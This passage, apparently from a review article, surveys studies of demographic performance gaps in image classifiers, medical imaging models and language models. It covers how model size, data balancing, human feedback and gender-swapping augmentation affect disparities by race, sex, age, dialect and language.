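| Network | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
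| ResNet with 34 layers | 96.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 93.4% | 3.3 points |
| ResNet with 50 layers | 96.8% | 95.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 2.7 points |
| ResNet with 100 layers | 97.1% | 95.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 2.2 points |

Here the larger model helped the worse-served groups. Increasing the network from 34 to 100 layers cut errors on African faces by 30% and on Caucasian faces by 14%. The gap also shrank on the four reduced training sets of 24,500 people that were tested at all three model sizes, though on one of them by only 0.1 points. The deepest network was more accurate than the shallowest on every category in all five sets.

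This differs from the flat results that Pham and colleagues found for networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds and CelebA. One possible reason is that face matching offers no comparable shortcut. The test compares faces within a category, so knowing the category doesn't help a network decide whether two photographs show the same person. A larger network can then only do better by learning more about faces, and the categories with the most errors have the most room to improve. The evidence comes from one collection of faces, apparently with one training run for each network. A gap of two points also remained at the largest size, even though each category had the same number of people.

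### Skin lesions by sex and age

Medical studies can vary the make-up of the training data in the same way. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. Their main collection had 35,884 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. They built training sets with exact proportions of men and women or of age groups, each with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, and tested each network on a balanced set. They measured performance by AUC, the ranking measure that Müller and Berens used on chest X-rays.

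The experiment on sex compared seven training sets of the same size, ranging from all men to all women. As the share of men fell, the score for men went down and the score for women went up. The gap in favour of men was large when men made up 95% or 100% of the training data, and it was gone when the numbers were equal. Balancing the data therefore closed the gap partly by raising the score for women and partly by lowering the score for men, as one would expect when each added image of a woman replaces one of a man.

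The network also did equally well on both sexes when women made up 75% or 95% of the training data, so equal numbers weren't necessary. A small gap in favour of women appeared only when the training data included no men. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that networks learn cues specific to men, such as body hair, more easily than cues specific to women.

Networks performed best on each sex when trained only on that sex. This doesn't show that mixing the sexes does harm. The training sets were all the same size, so an all-male set had twice as many images of men as the balanced one.

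The results for age were different. Raumanns and colleagues compared a training set skewed towards younger patients, a balanced one and one skewed towards older patients. In all three cases, the network did best on patients aged 50 or under and worst on those over 80. The sets differed in size, so the proportions they report imply roughly these numbers of training images:

| Training set | Images in total | Patients aged 50 or under | Patients over 80 |
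|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed younger | 4,740 | 1,659 | 237 |
| Balanced | 4,120 | 824 | 824 |
| Skewed older | 2,348 | 117 | 822 |

The last training set had seven times as many images of the oldest patients as of the youngest, but the network still did better on the youngest, so a shortage of examples can't explain the gap. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles, changes in pigment and visible blood vessels in older skin mask the signs of disease, which would make age a case of unequal difficulty like those in the previous section.

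The gap between age groups was smallest with the set skewed towards older patients, but that set had no more images of patients over 80 than the balanced one, and mainly had fewer images of younger patients. The score for the youngest group dropped slightly, so the gap narrowed at least partly because the model did worse on that group. More images of older patients might still help them, but these experiments can't show by how much, because none used more than about 820 images of patients over 80.

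Raumanns and colleagues ran each experiment with several random splits but did not use significance tests because they had so few runs. They also tested their networks on smartphone photographs from Brazil and dermatoscope images from Italy. Scores dropped sharply on both, and the sex ratio in the training data had a weaker effect, so a balance that closes the gap in one collection may not close it in another.

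Other medical studies that Raumanns and colleagues cite had mixed results. A commercial skin cancer classifier trained mostly on images of men showed no significant difference between the sexes on a balanced test. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the size of its training set, more than 150,000 images, made up for the imbalance. A network for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans did markedly better on women than on men, even though it was trained on equal numbers of each.

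One study found that a widely used pretrained chest X-ray model had encoded patients' sex and race and that its performance differed significantly between those groups. The study doesn't show whether balancing would have helped. In the chest X-ray experiment by Müller and Berens, oversampling greatly improved results on patients who didn't fit the link between sex and diagnosis in the training data. But Müller and Berens had created that link by selecting the training images, so balancing had a strong shortcut to remove. In the skin lesion data, each group had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions overall, and the remaining gap between age groups had some other cause.

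### Group information that survives balancing

Some studies measure how easily a classifier can recover a person's group but don't compare errors across groups. Their results are relevant to what balancing can remove from a model, but they don't show that anyone receives worse treatment.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied networks that recognise objects (the COCO dataset) or people's activities (imSitu) in photographs. They trained a second network to guess whether a photograph showed a man or a woman, using only the first network's outputs. For comparison, they also guessed gender from the correct labels, which can be correlated with it. If most photographs with a plate show women, for example, the label "plate" makes it more likely that the photograph shows a woman.

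They then discarded photographs until each object or activity appeared equally often with men and with women. For comparison, they added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the network, and made guesses from those labels. The excess in the last column is how much better the guesses from the network's outputs were.

| Dataset | Training photographs | Gender guessed from correct labels | Gender guessed from network's outputs | Excess |
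|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all data | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, all data | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

After balancing, gender could be predicted from the labels only slightly better than chance, which is 50%. It could still be predicted more accurately from the networks' outputs, and the difference was as large as before. Wang and colleagues call this difference bias amplification, which differs from the ratio of gaps that Subramonian and colleagues measure. Balancing also made the networks worse at recognising objects, because it left them less training data. Their average precision on COCO fell from 58.2% to 48.2%.

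They suggest that unlabelled features cause the problem. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in pictures of cooking. A network may learn to associate children with cooking, and if children appear more often with women, it will predict cooking more often for women. Similarly, in the green cross experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, balancing one attribute did not stop the network from relying on another, misleading one.

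Part of the excess may come from how it was measured. The guessing network received continuous scores from the object network but only yes-or-no values from the labels, and scores can carry more information. But some of the excess seems to have been avoidable. Training the object network so that a second network could not recover gender from its internal features cut the excess by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

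Microscope slides also contain demographic information. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (November 2026), Chen, Verma and colleagues analysed 1.3 million slides of stained tissue from 257,322 patients at a New York hospital group. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex, age group or self-reported race from slides of each of 25 organs, then trained the networks again after resampling the cases so that each demographic class appeared equally often. The scores are AUROC (another name for AUC) averaged over organs, and a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

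| Predicted attribute | Original mix | Balanced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | 0.822 | −0.006 |
| Age group | 0.733 | 0.726 | −0.007 |
| Self-reported race | 0.662 | 0.644 | −0.018 |

Balancing made race slightly harder to predict in all 25 organs, but it removed only about a ninth of the predictive power above guessing. Class size also didn't determine how well the networks did. They identified Black patients better than White patients, who were more numerous, and the youngest and oldest age groups better than the larger groups in between.

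Some diagnoses are more common in some groups, so a patient's disease could also reveal their group. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained networks on small balanced sets of cases, either with similar diagnoses or drawn at random. The average score for race was 0.594 with similar diagnoses, down from 0.607 with random cases. In skin it was still 0.728, possibly because pigment is visible in the tissue, and the score for sex in stomach tissue was 0.865. The information may come from the tissue itself, from doctors' choices about whom to biopsy, or from other differences in care.

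These figures measure information in the images, not a gap in diagnosis. A network trained to detect cancer might use the same information as a shortcut, but Chen and colleagues stress that being able to predict race from images doesn't show that a clinical model uses race. They cite a study of many cancers that found significant differences in performance by race, gender or age in 29.3% of diagnostic tasks, but add that such differences don't prove that a model used the patient's group either.

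## Evidence from language and image-text models

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the web. The theory about overparameterised networks applies only in part to such models and to image-text models. They have billions of parameters, but their training collections are so large that they seldom fit every example and can't memorise all the rare cases. Extra weight on rare examples should therefore keep more of its effect than it does in a network with zero training error. The earlier problems can return when developers finetune such a model on a small labelled dataset, as happened with BERT on CivilComments.

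Groups are also hard to identify, because nobody labels web pages by their authors' race or dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. Even at 0.18%, subsampling the other documents to match the number in this dialect would discard more than 99.6% of the text.

Language models also have a different training goal. A network that classifies birds by their backgrounds makes mistakes on waterbirds on land, whereas a language model that predicts "she" after "the nurse said that" will usually be right about its training text, where the pattern is common. A larger model may learn the pattern more precisely, so better prediction can bring stronger stereotypes. It may also make fewer mistakes on questions that have a right answer, so tests of learned associations and tests of errors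 or decisions can give opposite results.

### Stereotypes as models grow

In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained BERT in four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters, on Wikipedia, on a large scrape of the web and on a mixture of the two, using the same text for every size. Larger models generally gave more negative completions to sentences about some 50 identity groups, such as Muslims or elderly people. In the same models, the gap between "he" and "she" across 28 occupations grew slightly with size after training on Wikipedia, but seemed to shrink with size after training on the web scrape.

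They then finetuned each model to detect toxic comments and counted how often it flagged harmless sentences about each group. The typical rate of false alarms and the spread between groups both fell with model size, whatever the pretraining text. Words such as "gay" and "homosexual" still caused unusually many false alarms at every size. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (Tal, Magar and Schwartz, 2022) had found similarly mixed results within single tests, where larger models made fewer errors but a larger share of those errors followed gender stereotypes.

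Newer models also learn stronger associations as they grow. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, tested 24 models in 30 European languages on sentences tied to 16 gender stereotypes, such as "I am emotional". Each sentence has a masculine and a feminine version. If $P_m$ and $P_f$ are the average probabilities per token (word or piece of a word) that a model gives the two versions, its preference for the masculine one is

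$$r=\frac{P_m}{P_m+P_f}$$

Rowe and colleagues average $r$ over the sentences tied to stereotypes about men, then over those about women, and divide the first average by the second. A result of 1 means no stereotyping. The score rose with model size in every family they tested at several sizes. Across five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 13 of the 16 stereotypes grew stronger. They think this is because more capable models pick up such patterns better. The score measures which sentences a model assigns high probability to, and it doesn't show that the model would treat a man and a woman differently.

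How a test poses its questions also affects the trend. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) correlated parameter counts with bias across ten models, using five tests and three attributes (gender, race and religion). When the models had to compare groups directly, all 15 correlations were positive and nine were statistically significant. When they judged each group alone, only one correlation was significant. The models came from different families, so size was not the only difference between them.

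### Fewer biased answers or fewer answers

Some tests ask questions that have a right answer, such as the 58,492 in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). A question might describe a man and a woman at an engineering event and ask which is the engineer. If the text doesn't say, the right answer is "unknown", and choosing the man follows a stereotype. In other versions, the text says who the engineer is, so "unknown" is wrong.

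In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) gave this test to three families of small models, using five wordings of the instructions.

| Family | Parameters | Accuracy, smallest model | Accuracy, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 8 billion | 49.1% | 89.3% |
| Gemma-3 | 1 to 12 billion | 39.4% | 91.9% |
| SmolLM2 | 0.135 to 1.7 billion | 32.3% | 43.3% |

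Paxton and colleagues found that accuracy rose with each increase in model size, but bias followed no simple trend. If every biased answer counts as wrong, the largest Gemma-3 model gave biased answers to at most 8% of the questions. The smallest could have given far more, or it could have given few because it often answered "unknown".

Paxton and colleagues observed the second possibility when they also stored each model's parameters with less numerical precision, which makes models cheaper to run. Of 50 such versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original, and 20 of those also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In one version of the largest SmolLM2, biased answers fell by 15 percentage points and wrong uses of "unknown" rose by 16, while accuracy barely changed. When they then removed the "unknown" option from questions on which models had chosen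 it, larger Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models tended to go against the stereotype more often on negatively worded questions and to follow it more often on the others.

Image-text models show no common trend either. *Melange* (2026) measures how much a fairness score drops when a model works from pictures instead of text alone. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the drop shrank steadily from 0.345 with 3 billion parameters to 0.098 with 72 billion. In the InternVL3.5 family, the 38-billion-parameter model had the largest drop of all the models tested. *AesBiasBench* (2025) found that the preceding generation, InternVL2.5, became steadily less biased between 1 and 38 billion parameters when judging the beauty of pictures for users of different identities, though according to the paper the larger models probably also had broader training data.

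### The effect of human feedback

After a chatbot learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to produce answers that people rate highly. Larger and newer models have often had more of this training, so differences between models may come from it rather than from size.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models separately for covert and overt prejudice in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. *Nature* published the study as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They showed models a sentence in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or its equivalent in Standard American English, and compared the traits that the models linked to the speaker. This test measures covert prejudice because the prompts never mentioned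 race. In the overt test, the prompts named African Americans.

Larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice, even though they were better at predicting African American English. This trend is based on several model families, and the only models trained with human feedback, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were also the newest, so it may mix the effects of size and feedback. Comparing GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had no such training, is more informative about feedback. The table gives the average favourability of the traits that each model linked most strongly to African Americans, on a scale from −2 to 2.

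| Test | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert, prompt gives dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt change was large, but the covert change was not statistically significant. The two models may differ in more than human feedback, but general improvement does not easily explain the contrast between the rows.

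Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to judge defendants in imaginary trials. When the only evidence was a single statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively.

Later studies also found that further training doesn't reliably remove stereotypes. Rowe and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and found that some became more stereotyped. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) examined ten reward models, which score answers during this kind of training. Each scored the same answer to a question asked in Standard American English and in African American English. Five gave significantly higher scores for the Standard American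 English version, three favoured the African American English version and two showed no clear preference. Human feedback therefore may not necessarily push every model in the same direction.

### More pictures and worse labels

Developers usually train larger models on more data, and the data can have its own effect on disparities. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from the web. They gave the models portraits from a research collection and a set of labels that included "human being" and "criminal". The share of Black women whose top label was "criminal" rose from 21.2% with the smaller dataset to 41.3% with the larger. For Black men, the average score for that label rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

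These errors concern individual faces, so they are more direct evidence of harm than a test of associations. The result also contrasts with the tests by Sarridis and colleagues, in which models trained on more data tended to do better on CelebA's worst group. More examples helped with hair colour in CelebA, but here they strengthened a harmful association that the web text presumably contained.

A 2024 follow-up tested 14 models. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), training on the larger dataset made models less likely to label people as animals. But it also raised the probability of the "criminal" label by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in some large models, while lowering it in some smaller ones.

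### Gaps between languages

Many language models make more errors in other languages than in English. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated into ten languages a test in which AI agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar. To isolate the effect of model size, they tested four Qwen-3.5 models. Three of these use only some of their parameters for each token, and the table lists that number as "active". The success rates were calculated from the averages and gaps in the paper.

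| Parameters, in billions (active) | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (3) | 17.9% | 9.8% | 8.1 points |
| 122 (10) | 19.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 points |
| 27 (27) | 27.6% | 17.2% | 10.4 points |
| 397 (17) | 31.6% | 18.9% | 12.7 points |

On average, users of every language would do better with the largest model, but the gap in percentage points is more than 50% wider than with the first. The relative gap shrinks slightly, with English speakers going from 1.8 to 1.7 times as likely to succeed. Stronger models also have gaps. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the English tasks within three attempts and 73.6% of the non-English ones.

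Part of the measured gap between languages comes from errors in the test. For Claude Opus 4.7, Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55% of the gap to mistakes by the agent, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to faulty grading. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) also warns that translation errors distort such comparisons. In that paper's first results, GPT-5 did 17.6% worse in French than in English, which is surprising because there is so much French training text.

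*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected exam questions in 91 languages and translated them into English, the opposite direction from the agent test. Faulty translations therefore lower the English score and hide part of a gap, whereas in the agent test they exaggerate it. The first pair of columns below covers questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as mathematics, and gives the English score minus the original-language score. The second pair compares questions about widely documented regional facts with questions about facts found mainly in local sources, both asked in the original language.

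| Family (billions of parameters) | English advantage, smallest | English advantage, largest | Local-knowledge gap, smallest | Local-knowledge gap, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 to 27) | 9.2 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen 3 (8 to 32) | 9.6 | 7.3 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 to 70) | 16.3 | 10.1 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Aya Expanse (8 to 32) | 16.5 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 18.5 |
| Apertus (8 to 70) | 9.2 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 12.9 |

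The advantage of English shrank in four of the five model families. But Romanou and colleagues' regression across all the open models found only a small narrowing that could be due to chance. The gap in local knowledge widened in four families. Some of the small models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, whether or not the questions required local knowledge, which left them little room for a gap.

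Some of the knowledge the models lack may not be in any of their training data. On 13.6% of the regional questions, the 23 models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the largest shares of these questions. Extra parameters can't supply facts that the data don't contain. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about an image-text model. With a larger image network, the model's gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages widened from 0.114 to 0.143 on a measure of whether equivalent words in two languages pick out the same part of a picture.

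Translation is a more hopeful case. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) found that the quality gap between related and unrelated pairs of languages was 5.99 points for models with up to 7 billion parameters and 3.98 points for those with more than 30 billion. In *M-GATE* (2026), average scores for poorly resourced languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive releases, while those for well-resourced languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. However, well-resourced languages had little room to improve, and newer models differ from older ones in data and training as well as size.

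Further training can widen the gap between languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested the linguistic knowledge of six model families and found that models did worse after further training, especially in languages with little training text. Even before further training, the largest Gemma 3 model scored 98.6% in the best-resourced languages and 66.7% in the least-resourced, where guessing would score 50%.

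### Gaps between dialects

Dialects allow a cleaner comparison because a test can keep the question the same and change only the wording. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) introduced 1,216 reasoning problems in both Standard and African American English, with the African American English versions written by people. Yang corrected the set and tested newer models on it. These results are for models that reasoned step by step.

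| Models, smaller and larger | Accuracy gap, smaller | Accuracy gap, larger | Ratio of errors, smaller | Ratio of errors, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | 5.7 points | 4.4 points | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 3, 12 and 27 billion | 4.2 points | 1.6 points | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Qwen 3, 8 and 27 billion | 1.5 points | 4.4 points | 1.08 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.5 mini and GPT-5.5 | 3.4 points | 3.1 points | 1.34 | 1.35 |

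Every model did worse in African American English, and size had no consistent effect. The smaller Qwen model had a small overall gap because its better results in African American English on planning problems partly offset its worse results on the other three kinds. GPT-5.5 answered 91.1% of the Standard English questions correctly, but made about a third more errors on the same questions in African American English.

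Yang tested whether the way models split text into tokens could cause the accuracy gap between dialects. African American English needs about 0.07 more tokens per word on average than Standard American English. When Yang made nine models read one character at a time instead, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four. Yang also compared the training updates that different texts would cause. Updates from two dialect versions of the same question pointed in less similar directions than updates from two unrelated documents in Standard American English. This suggests that models learn the dialects partly as separate material, in which case the small share of African American English in the training data matters.

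### Balancing text by swapping gender

Developers can balance text without discarding any of it by adding altered copies. Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, proposed swapping gendered words, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. A program finds words from a list of pairs, such as "man" and "woman", and replaces each with its partner. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), a sentence about a woman who cleaned the kitchen is kept, and a copy about a man who did so is added.

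Suppose that 90 of 100 sentences about nurses use "she" and 10 use "he". Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped gives 100 of each. Because the rest of each sentence stays the same, this also balances gender against all the surrounding words. Reweighting examples can't always do this, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found with image-text data.

Simply swapping the gendered words in copied training text can produce errors, such as calling Queen Elizabeth a king. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a man who has hot flashes because of menopause. More careful versions of the method leave a word unchanged when it refers to a named person. The method also makes the training data much larger and affects only the words on its list of swaps.

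*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) compared two ways of training BERT with gender-swapped copies of Wikipedia sentences. The first trained a model from scratch on both the original and swapped sentences. The second trained an existing model further on the swapped sentences alone. The second method changed the links between gender and profession more, but sometimes reversed them. For example, if 90% of the nurses in the original sentences are women, 90% of those in the swapped sentences are men, so training further on only the swapped sentences can lead the model to associate nurses with men.

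Evidence is mixed on whether swapping gendered words reduces disparities in later use. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* reports that, in tests of which person a pronoun refers to, swapping narrowed the gap in errors between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. But in the 2020 experiments with BERT, swapping helped most on tests built from the same list of gendered words, so the benefit may not extend far beyond that list. Ali and colleagues cite research in which reducing bias in a pretrained model did little for gaps after finetuning, because the finetuning data explained those gaps better. Much of this work used models far smaller than current ones, and it is unclear how well swapping works in larger models.

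The evidence that adding data reduces disparities is clearer for languages. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) varied the number of languages in the later training of Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models, then tested them on mathematics and on calling software tools. Poorly resourced languages gained most from each addition, while well-resourced ones levelled off, so the gap narrowed without making the well-resourced languages worse. The exception was the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which got slightly worse at calling tools after the first four or five languages. A small model may lack the capacity to benefit from more languages.

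But a broader mix doesn't guarantee a small gap. Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model designed to support languages more equally, scored 36.0% on the universal questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* in the original languages and 46.3% in English. Its 10.3-point gap was slightly wider than that of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which was also more accurate on both versions. Wider coverage can also strengthen stereotypes. Rowe and colleagues found higher stereotype scores in models that supported more of the 30 European languages, probably because those models had learned the languages better.
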